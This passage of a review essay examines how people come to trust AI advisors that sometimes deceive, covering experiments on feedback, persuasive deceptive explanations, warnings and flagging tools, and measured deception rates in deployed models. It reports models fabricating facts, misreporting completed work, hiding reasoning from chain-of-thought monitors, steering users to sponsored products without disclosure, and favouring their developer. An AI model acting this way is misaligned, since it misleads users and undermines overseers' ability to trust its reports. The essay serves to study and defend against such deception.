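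The design of Jones and colleagues' experiments ruled out this kind of learning. Every advisor agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions, and the student was right on exactly two. When a person is right half the time, the formula gives 50 per cent agreement whatever the advisor's accuracy. The students also had only four conversations to learn from, rather than 100 encounters. So the results show that people cannot judge an advisor without feedback when their own judgment is no better than chance, but they may be able to when they know more.

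Agreement is still a weak defence against rare lies. Suppose that all 300 questions have two options and that the woman would get 70 per cent of them right alone. An assistant that made only its honest errors, 7 per cent, would agree with her 67.2 per cent of the time. If it also lied on 3 per cent, it would agree with her 66.0 per cent of the time. Over 300 questions, chance alone typically shifts the agreement rate by almost 3 points, so she could not notice the difference. If the lies fell on subjects she knew nothing about, she would learn nothing from agreement.

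Agreement can also mislead, because, as Pescetelli and Yeung point out, someone who judges by it will overrate an advisor who shares her mistakes. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed how this works with a machine. They had 301 people predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with help from a simulated model. The first 20 predictions were ones most people felt sure about, and the model agreed with the majority on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of them, depending on the participant's group. The model was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, and nobody received feedback.

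On ten further predictions that people felt unsure about, the group whose model had agreed with them most often followed its advice more than the group whose model had agreed least, even when the advice was wrong. The first group also rated their model as more accurate, competent and reliable. An assistant could therefore gain undeserved trust by agreeing with what its user already firmly believes, then use that trust to influence her on questions she can't answer.

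Feedback on the model's overall performance was enough to change this. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable effect on their reliance.

### When outcomes teach the wrong lesson

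People can learn how a decision turned out without learning whether the advice was good. In the two experiments of *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 1,511 people estimated the chance that each of a series of couples would go on a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. After each revision, some of them learned whether the couple had gone on that date.

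Feedback raised the weight people gave to the AI's advice, but it improved their accuracy much less. It reduced their errors modestly in one experiment and made no detectable difference to them in the other. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no reliable effect on the weight people gave its advice.

The researchers traced part of the shortfall to extreme reactions. People went beyond the AI's estimate on 8 per cent of predictions without feedback and 21 per cent with it. For example, someone at 50 per cent might see the AI's estimate of 70 and move to 90. People also moved away from the AI's advice more often with feedback, on nearly 7 per cent of predictions compared with 3 per cent without it. Each outcome was either yes or no, so an estimate of 70 per cent always looked too low or too high once people knew the answer.

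When people moved towards the AI's estimate and it turned out worse than their own, they also gave its advice less weight on the next couple of decisions. This made them less accurate, because the AI was better than most people on average. A single bad outcome is much weaker evidence about an advisor than the clear right answers that Jones and colleagues supplied.

### Telling people how good the advisor is

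Users who can't learn an advisor's record for themselves could be told it. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) with 545 people, who read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Each participant guessed the honest contestant in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Participants earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

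The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. The researchers told half of the participants how many it got right. In the table, a switch means that a participant replaced their own guess with a different one from the AI, and the change in accuracy is measured from first guesses to final guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
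|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who weren't told how accurate the AI was expected it to be right on about three of the five. They relied on the worst advisor almost as much as on the best, and using the worst one made them less able to spot the honest contestant than they had been alone. Telling people how accurate the advisor was removed that loss. It changed little for the best advisor, which was already as accurate as people expected.

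The benefit of disclosing the AI's record to users of the worst advisor is less certain than the researchers suggest. Final accuracy was almost the same whether the record was hidden (26 per cent) or disclosed (25 per cent). The hidden-record group lost five points because it had started at about 31 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the other group, and this difference arose before anyone saw the AI's guesses. The evidence that disclosure reduced reliance on poor advice is stronger than the evidence that it led to more right answers.

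Disclosing an advisor's overall accuracy also corrects only a person's general level of reliance. If the company behind the woman's assistant published the assistant's true accuracy of 90 per cent, she would have more reason to follow every recommendation, including the nine deceptive ones. A separate figure for each subject would help her more, because it might reveal that the advice on supplements was worse than the rest. But the company would have little reason to publish the figure for supplements, because it instructed the assistant to favour its partner's products.

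## Whether a persuasive explanation outweighs the advisor's record

A user who knows that her assistant is right 90 per cent of the time still has to decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. She may base that decision on the assistant's explanation, because the explanation is about that recommendation, while the record is the same for all the assistant's advice.

### What a deceptive explanation adds to a bare verdict

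*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an explanation influences people who know nothing about the advisor's record. It reports the results for the 589 participants who judged news headlines, which the mistaken trivia item about flight recorders does not affect. Of these participants, 289 saw only a verdict and 300 also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3.

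A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the total effect in both cases. People gave the AI's verdicts considerable weight even without reasons. Half of those verdicts were deceptive, but the researchers told participants this only at the end.

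Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This does not show that the lies were better argued, because the researchers measured the size of each change in either direction, and people who start near the right answer have little room to move towards it. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up only one point but down three. The researchers also did not include this comparison in the analysis plan they registered in advance.

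Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict could be false even if everything in the explanation were true. The one for "Abort-a-Palooza" seems to be invalid, since a bus tour with a stop in Raleigh would not prove that Planned Parenthood had announced an event by that name. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation. (One sentence in the 2024 preprint mistakenly reports that invalid explanations increased belief, which the published version corrects.) For true headlines, invalid explanations misled people as much as valid ones.

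The researchers suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but this would help only against lies that rely on them. In the opening example, the assistant tells the woman that the cheaper supplement never reaches the bloodstream. If that were true, she would be right not to buy it. The argument is valid but its premise is false, so she needs to know something about supplements to resist it.

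Reflective thinking and self-reported knowledge did not protect people much either. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less susceptible. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. Bare verdicts more easily misled people who trusted the AI more, but trust did not detectably change the extra effect of an explanation. Explanations may therefore persuade people regardless of how much they trust the source, although participants rated their trust only after the task.

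### How much an explanation should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a benchmark for weighing an explanation against a record:

odds that the advice is good = odds from the record × (chance of a convincing explanation if the advice is good / chance of one if it is bad)

A convincing explanation should raise a user's trust in a recommendation only to the extent that good recommendations come with convincing explanations more often than bad ones do. Suppose 90 per cent of an advisor's past recommendations were good, so the odds that the next one is good are 9 to 1. If 80 per cent of good recommendations but only 40 per cent of bad ones come with a convincing explanation, such an explanation doubles the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. If good and bad recommendations come with convincing explanations equally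 often, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the user should ignore the explanation and rely on the record and her own knowledge.

### Forty explanations in a row

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured this difference with 205 people from an American university and a crowdworking site. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic knowledge, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong and came with misleading explanations that the language model Llama 3.3 had written in the same range of styles. Participants were never told the correct answers.

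For each question, participants rated their trust in the explanation from 1 to 7. They also said whether they had judged by the explanation, by their own confidence in the answer, or by their general trust in AI.

| Average trust rating | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Judged by own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
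| Judged by trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People said they had judged by the explanation on about 65 per cent of the questions, and on those they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. By the benchmark, the explanations gave them almost no information. On the roughly one-fifth of questions where they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

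This contrast probably overstates the power of explanations, because participants chose their reasons after seeing the answers. Someone who knew an answer was wrong would usually say they had relied on their own knowledge, so the cases left under "explanation" are mostly ones where people noticed nothing wrong. Across all questions, wrong answers scored 0.37 points lower than right ones, so people could tell them apart to some extent.

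People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on the hard questions, or in medicine and business, where they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. These are subjects on which people are especially likely to want advice. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while in the older groups the gap was about half a point or more. The misleading explanations that earned the most trust tended to cite research or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattering and sympathetic ones earned less, so someone who watches for obvious salesmanship may miss the most effective lies.

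Fan and colleagues treat trust in a wrong answer as a successful attack on the user. But participants never gave answers of their own, so the study can show how much they trusted the advice but not how often they would have followed it.

### Whether people carried anything over from earlier answers

Fan and colleagues also looked at whether people's trust in an explanation depended on whether the previous answer had been right or wrong. This changed the next rating by only 0.01 points, which is not a detectable effect. They conclude that people judge each explanation almost entirely on its own.

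The result fits that conclusion, but participants could hardly have done otherwise, because nobody told them whether the previous answer was right and they had no record to weigh against the next explanation. An advisor that gets 10 out of 40 four-option questions right does no better than random guessing, and anyone who knew this would have had good reason to ignore it. Yet the average rating for wrong answers was about 4.4, above the midpoint of the scale.

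Ratings fell slowly, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the series. Fan and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated exposure to misleading explanations. Boredom could also explain it, since sessions averaged 45 minutes and no comparison group saw mostly right answers. Participants' opinions of AI in general did not shift clearly in either direction. About 10 per cent went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11 per cent went the other way.

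The paper's strongest claim about learning is that repeatedly detecting misleading explanations reduces trust. After a single detection, people's next rating averaged 4.1, and after ten in a row it averaged nearly 2. But Fan and colleagues counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, whether or not the person had any idea the answer was wrong. So the finding shows only that low ratings tend to follow low ratings, which would happen even if nobody learned anything.

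Suppose that half of the participants are sceptics who give a low rating 80 per cent of the time, and the other half are trusting people who do so 20 per cent of the time. These rates never change. Overall, half of the ratings are low. After one low rating, the person is probably a sceptic, so the chance that the next rating is also low is 68 per cent. After two in a row it is 76 per cent, and after ten it is 80 per cent. This rise would look like growing distrust.

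The real participants differed enough for this to matter. Their personal averages were typically almost a full point above or below the group average of about 4.5. Given that spread and the variation in each person's own ratings, the best guess for someone's eleventh rating is about 78 per cent of the way from the group average to the average of her first ten. If her first ten averaged 2, we would expect about 2.5 next even if she had learned nothing, and if they averaged 6, about 5.7. Fan and colleagues report nearly 2 after ten low ratings and just above 5.8 after ten high ones. Stable differences between people could explain most of the pattern, and perhaps all of it. The null effect of the previous answer is better evidence, because the questions came in random order.

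### When people do know the record

Testing whether an explanation outweighs a record requires letting people learn the record and then varying the explanation, and Jones and colleagues came closest to doing this. Even students who knew that their advisor had been wrong every time sometimes gave up a right answer they were almost sure of, and they did so more often after a conversation than after a bare hint. A known bad record therefore seems to weaken an argument greatly, but the argument can still mislead people. Jones and colleagues think that misplaced trust is most likely when people lack both feedback and a confident understanding of the topic, and that this may describe much of everyday AI use.

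When an advisor rarely lies, its record and its explanation seldom conflict. If the woman knows that her assistant is right nine times in ten, both its record and its deceptive explanation give her reason to follow its recommendation for the more expensive supplement, so the explanation only has to outweigh her own knowledge.

### Whether warnings and training help

People may learn something from practice alone, as they seemed to in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. Researchers have also tried to prepare people directly, often drawing on inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961. In this theory, people who have met a weakened form of a misleading argument should be better at resisting the full-strength version, much as a vaccine protects against disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI on this principle, by letting them experience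 its failures.

A few sentences of warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with a language model that tried to change their minds. Some first read that such models make honest mistakes but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent. Because the models had not changed attitudes much, this was a reduction of only about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 3.2 in the other, where the result fell just short of statistical significance.

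The sceptical instruction described earlier, which warned people only about errors, made almost no difference to how they used an AI's advice. Warning people about a possible motive may work better than warning them about mistakes, although the tasks were too different for a firm comparison. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some people also learned which way the model would argue, and they resisted its arguments no better than those given only the general warning. The warning may therefore have made people less receptive to the arguments in general, without helping them find the flaws.

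If the warning made people discount AI explanations in general, honest ones would lose influence too. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable fall in people's general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least partly selective. But trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do with advice, and every model in these experiments was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

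*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that ran the 40-question study, gives some evidence on legitimate persuasion. Some of its 274 participants took a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the reply that would earn the higher reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to a charity, one asked for money for no specific cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

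The tutorial lowered a chatbot's odds of success by 42 per cent, a result that was only just statistically significant. The success rate fell for all three chatbots, including the two that the researchers considered ethical, so the tutorial may also have weakened honest persuasion. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show by how much. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). The researchers see this as a sign that people responded differently to the two requests, but the evidence is weak because it leaves out everyone who refused.

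Warnings can also lower trust without showing people what to do instead. In the experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using language models for health questions trusted them less but were no more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew more about AI did become more confident in their decisions, while those who knew less lost more trust and did not gain confidence.

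It is unclear how long these gains last. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after a single conversation, and the tutorial's participants used their chatbot in the same session. A user who reads a warning in January may have received hundreds of good recommendations by June, each making the warning seem less relevant.

A warning on the misleading reply itself would not depend on her memory, and could in principle leave honest replies alone. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface with such warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to steer them towards a harmful belief. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw a tag under each manipulative reply. They could click on the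 reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's target without these flags, but only 3.3 points with them. People who saw the flags also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Even so, about 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent questioned the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation and did not include an honest chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether unflagged advice would have kept its influence. General trust in AI fell both among people who had seen the flags and among those who learned of the manipulation only afterwards.

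The flags were reliable because the interface displayed the tactic and motive, if any, that the chatbot had chosen before each reply. Outside the laboratory, software would have to identify the tactic from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this on 100 replies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The software's agreement with two human judges was 0.01 to 0.11. The judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, even though both were researchers on the study and knew that the chatbot was manipulative.

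## How often, when and at what stakes the advisor deceives

In most experiments with deceptive advisors, at least half of the advice was deceptive, and people may respond differently to an advisor that seldom deceives them. Even the closest match to an occasional liar, the advisor in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, lied one time in five, after telling four truths. Most of the evidence on rare deception therefore comes from measurements of real systems and from experiments on other kinds of rare events.

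### How often deployed models mislead people

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of real traffic. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. OpenAI ran this check shortly before release, using software that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering.

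*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown for ChatGPT conversations after release. A language model graded the last reply in each sampled conversation.

| Deceptive replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 322 |
| Misreporting completed work | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
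| Lying about tools | 65 | 207 |
| Four rarer behaviours | 121 | 96 |
| Total, if no reply falls into two categories | 954 | 1,131 |

The totals are about 1 per cent of replies. The total for GPT-5.2 is lower than the 1.6 per cent in its system card, probably because the two measurements used different samples and categories.

Many of these replies would do little harm to someone who wanted advice. For example, a false claim to have run a program matters more to a programmer than to a shopper. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty are the most relevant to advice, and together they appear in about one in 176 of GPT-5.4's replies. A person who received 300 replies in a year would expect about two such replies.

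These figures leave out much of the kind of deception in the opening example. The sample excluded traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own assistants. If a retailer instructed such an assistant to favour the retailer's own brand, its replies would not have appeared in the sample.

The estimates also depend on the model's reasoning being honest and readable. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could estimate these rates from public conversations. When the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the error in the estimates for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An ordinary user is worse placed than the grader because she sees one answer at a time and often does not know the subject.

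Newer models may be both more honest and harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour. But Astra was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, so the fall in measured deception could partly reflect better concealment.

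Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46 per cent of runs across 24 test environments, compared with 5.12 per cent for its predecessor, o3. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful did so in 28.36 per cent, which shows how much training can change a model's behaviour. The environments were designed to elicit deception, so rates from tests like these do not estimate how often users encounter it.

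Forecasting the rate for a new model is also difficult. OpenAI piloted one method in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), taking people's conversations with GPT-5.2, having GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and counting the deceptive replies. Williams and colleagues later tested an improved version, which predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 322. They also found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Even a user who learned her assistant's deception rate might find it out of date within months.

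### Advisors with something to sell

An advisor can deceive rarely overall but often on particular subjects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. In the instructions, they suggested but did not require that the model prioritize airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

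Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Models rarely lied about the facts, but they withheld information a customer would want. In a test of disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship 89 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 per cent.

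Suppose that one in 20 of the woman's questions is about a partner's product, and that her assistant misleads her in the partner's favour on 60 per cent of those. It then deceives her on 3 per cent of all her questions, as in the opening example. But it misleads her on most of the questions where the company has an interest, and she may not know which questions those are.

One user's experience might not help others, because two customers could honestly disagree about how trustworthy the same assistant was. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro's rates for the two groups differed by 57 percentage points.

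Some models slant their advice even when nobody has told them to. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, their developer, than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. In another test, a user asked for research on whether to take a less interesting job. Claude cited more papers that played down the value of interesting work when the offer came from Anthropic. The models seldom disclosed that the company involved had influenced their answers.

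These biases were often small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for comparing companies. It is also unclear whether the bias is deliberate. The researchers detected it by asking the same question many times with one detail changed. A user, who asks once and sees one plausible number, would have trouble finding it.

### Rare events are easy to miss

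Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Their participants looked for tools among overlapping, partly transparent objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When 1 per cent of the images did, they missed 30 per cent.

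Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that rarity changes people's threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to see it. Someone who almost never finds a tool becomes more willing to decide that there is none. Most attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Such practice would help with deceptive advice only if people could recognise a lie by looking closely, as they can recognise a tool.

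Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) found the same effect with messages meant to deceive. Participants handled 300 emails during simulated office work, and 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails were cyberattacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. This is the best available evidence on deception as rare as in the opening example, but each person in the 1 per cent group received only about three attacks. Email also differs from advice, because people know that strangers send malicious messages and have less reason to expect deception from an assistant they use every day.

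Even with the prevalence effect, rare deception may do less harm in total than frequent deception. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss about 35 of 500 tools at the higher prevalence and three of ten at the lower one. Similarly, an advisor that lies less often may get away with a larger share of its lies but mislead its user fewer times. Rare lies would do more harm in total only if each one did much more harm than a frequent lie.

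Trust can also survive failure rates well above 3 per cent. In a 2017 experiment by Yu and colleagues, people worked with an automated system that was right every time for 30 trials. It was then right 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the time in three blocks of 30 trials, in random order. Trust fell steadily in the 70 per cent block but not in the other two. One possible explanation is complacency. Another, based on the Beta model, is that 80 or 90 per cent accuracy is close to what a user with a favourable first impression would expect.

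### Learning about rare events from experience

People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed this in 2004 by giving two groups the same choices between gambles. One group read the odds. The other group had two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles, and could click them as many times as they liked before choosing.

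In one problem, people could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of those who had read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned from clicking.

Much of the difference came from small samples. People typically clicked about 15 times across both buttons. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a large loss has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. People also gave more weight to later draws than to earlier ones, so a loss they saw early counted for less.

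Both causes apply to advice. In the opening example, the woman discovers three of the nine lies, or one for every 100 recommendations. In a month with 25 questions, she has a 78 per cent chance of discovering none. If she judges the assistant mostly by the last month or so, she will usually think it has never misled her.

In Hertwig and colleagues' other problems, people who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes more weight than people who learned them from experience. A published deception rate of 3 per cent might therefore worry a new user more than it would worry someone who had used the assistant for a year. We can't tell from gambling experiments whether the new user would reject the right recommendations.

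### Early and late failures

Some researchers have varied when an advisor fails. Kahr and colleagues began with a simulated AI that was either accurate or inaccurate throughout. Participants estimated the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They trusted and relied on the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. Their trust in the accurate AI grew over the series, and their reliance did not decline. Explanations that resembled human reasoning raised reliance only when the AI was accurate. The researchers repeated the experiment and found similar results.

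In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), the same group had 208 people judge 14 legal cases with an AI that was usually right but made errors either early or late. Trust ratings fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly, but reliance fell significantly only after early errors. Late errors may therefore lower people's trust in an advisor for a while without making them follow it less.

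The two learning models from earlier sections give opposite predictions about whether an early or a late failure lowers trust more. Suppose a user initially expects 80 per cent of her advisor's recommendations to be good. In the Beta model, a failure after two good recommendations lowers her estimate by 6.4 points, and a failure after 12 lowers it by 4.0, because she has more good experience to weigh against it. Under the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the early failure lowers her estimate by 17.4 points and the late one by 19.7, because the late one surprises her more. The reliance results fit the Beta model better. Trust ratings may behave more like the prediction-error rule, since they fell after both early and late errors and then recovered quickly.

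*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven University of Technology, combines a study of early and late errors with longer studies, one of which used a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks. It reports that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they keep relying on a system too much or too little after its performance changes. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, which the thesis notes is not always appropriate. If an assistant lies 3 per cent of the time, a user's first few weeks are likely to be nearly free of lies, so she would usually anchor on a favourable impression.

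A longer experiment tested gradual changes in reliability. Ninety-eight people each judged 300 times whether a briefly shown pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a recommendation from an automated system. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard. The system's accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent in ten-point steps for one group and rose from 50 to 100 per cent for the other. Participants knew that the accuracy might vary but received no feedback.

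Trust in the worsening system fell, but only after a delay. Trust in the improving system also fell, and did not recover even when the system was right every time. In a second experiment, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 100 per cent, and trust grew for the first four blocks of 50 trials before levelling off. First impressions therefore mattered in both directions. The delay suggests that an advisor that starts well keeps some undeserved trust as it gets worse.

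People's trust in the improving system fell as its accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Their own accuracy rose, however, so they must have followed at least some of its recommendations despite trusting it less. Trust tracked the system's reliability more closely when people felt confident in their own ability, which fits Pescetelli and Yeung's account of how people learn without feedback.

These systems made honest errors, and their accuracy changed by up to 50 percentage points. A change from 100 to 97 per cent would be far harder to notice, even for someone looking for it.

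### When the lies fall on the decisions that matter

Counting right answers treats every decision as equally important. Suppose that 95 of a person's 100 decisions are worth 1 point each and the other five are worth 50 each, for a total of 345 points. Her advisor gives good advice on the 95 small decisions and lies on the five large ones. Without the advisor, she would get 60 per cent of the decisions right.

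| What she does | Average points, out of 345 |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 95 |
| Always decides alone | 207 |
| Follows on small decisions, decides large ones alone | 245 |
| Follows every recommendation, but checks five at random | about 108 |
| Follows every recommendation, but checks the five large ones | 345 |

The advisor has a 95 per cent track record, but she would score more than twice as many points by ignoring its advice as by always following it. If the five lies had come at random, always following the advice would have earned her about 328 points on average.

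High stakes alone are no reason to reject advice. If an advisor is 95 per cent likely to be right about a decision and a person deciding alone is 60 per cent likely to be right, she does better to follow the advice whether the decision is worth 1 point or 50. Higher stakes do increase what she gains from checking the advice. If one recommendation in 20 is bad, regardless of the stakes, checking a 1-point decision saves her 0.05 points on average, and checking a 50-point decision saves 2.5. Checking large decisions for this reason also protects her if the lies are concentrated there, even if she doesn't suspect it.

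She could hardly learn in time that the lies are concentrated in large decisions. Suppose she keeps a separate tally for those decisions, starting from the same 8-to-2 opinion as in the Beta model, and learns the truth after each one. Her estimate of the advisor's accuracy on them falls to 73 per cent after the first lie, 67 after the second, 62 after the third and 57 after the fourth. The fourth lie is the first to bring it below the 60 per cent she would manage alone, and by then only one large decision remains. She ends with 125 points on average. People make few very important decisions, so they learn slowly from them even with perfect feedback.

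Some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed trust AI less when more is at stake. But knowing a decision is serious may not be enough to spot a lie, as physicians in Barrit and colleagues' study showed.

### Advisors who build credibility in order to spend it

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why an advisor might lie when a decision is important. In his model, a person repeatedly depends on a better-informed advisor, who is either a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. Each time, the advisor reports a fact, the person acts on it, and she then learns whether the report was true. Some of these decisions matter more than others.

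The enemy can gain by telling the truth for a while. Honest reports help the person at the enemy's expense, but they also make her more likely to believe him on an occasion that matters more. When he does lie, she learns what he is and stops listening. The person in the model understands all this, so honest reports raise her trust only as far as an enemy might have lied instead. If *p* is the chance she first gives to the advisor being a friend, and *q* is the chance that an enemy tells the truth on any one occasion, then after *n* honest reports:

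chance of a friend = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*ⁿ)

If *p* is 80 per cent and an enemy would tell the truth half the time, four honest reports raise her estimate to 98.5 per cent. If an enemy would tell the truth nine times in ten, they raise it only to 86 per cent. If an enemy would always tell the truth on small matters, her estimate stays at 80 per cent however many honest reports she hears about them.

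A long record of good advice is strong evidence that an advisor is competent, but it can be weak evidence about its intentions. The Beta model does not capture this difference because it treats every good recommendation as evidence about every future one. Sobel's account assumes an advisor that cares about the future and knows which occasions matter. An assistant that follows a fixed instruction to favour a partner's products does not plan this way, but its lies may still be concentrated on expensive purchases because the partner makes its money on them.

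David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel tested how people behave when one repeatedly informs another and may lie, in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021). Each receiver played 20 periods with the same sender, who was either benevolent and always truthful, or malevolent with interests opposed to the receiver's. In each period, the sender reported on something the receiver could not see, the receiver stated a belief about it, and the receiver then learned whether the sender had lied. Period 5 counted for more than the others, and versions of the experiment differed in how much more it counted and how many senders were benevolent.

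About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth in the first four periods and lied in the fifth, which was the important one. This earned them more on average than the other strategies senders used. Most receivers were no more cautious in the important period if the sender had not lied before it, although they knew which period it was and received complete feedback throughout.

Ettinger and Jehiel compared these results with two theories. The first assumes that everyone reasons fully about everyone else's strategy, and it predicts that receivers would be warier in period 5 than they were. The second fitted the results better. It assumes that about three-quarters of the participants knew roughly how often malevolent senders lied overall but ignored that the rate could depend on the period.

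Coarse reasoning can mislead a receiver even when she observes every outcome correctly. Suppose that one sender in five is benevolent, and that the receiver believes malevolent senders lie half the time in every period. After four true reports, she will be 80 per cent sure that her sender is benevolent. But if a quarter of malevolent senders deliberately tell the truth all four times, the real chance is at most 50 per cent.

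The experiment used human senders with an incentive to deceive, and most of the possible senders in the worked example are malevolent. A user of a commercial assistant has much better reason to start with a favourable opinion of it. But the third experiment by Jones and colleagues used the same sequence of four truths and a lie, and in both experiments the lie still deceived most people, even though they had received feedback on the earlier answers.

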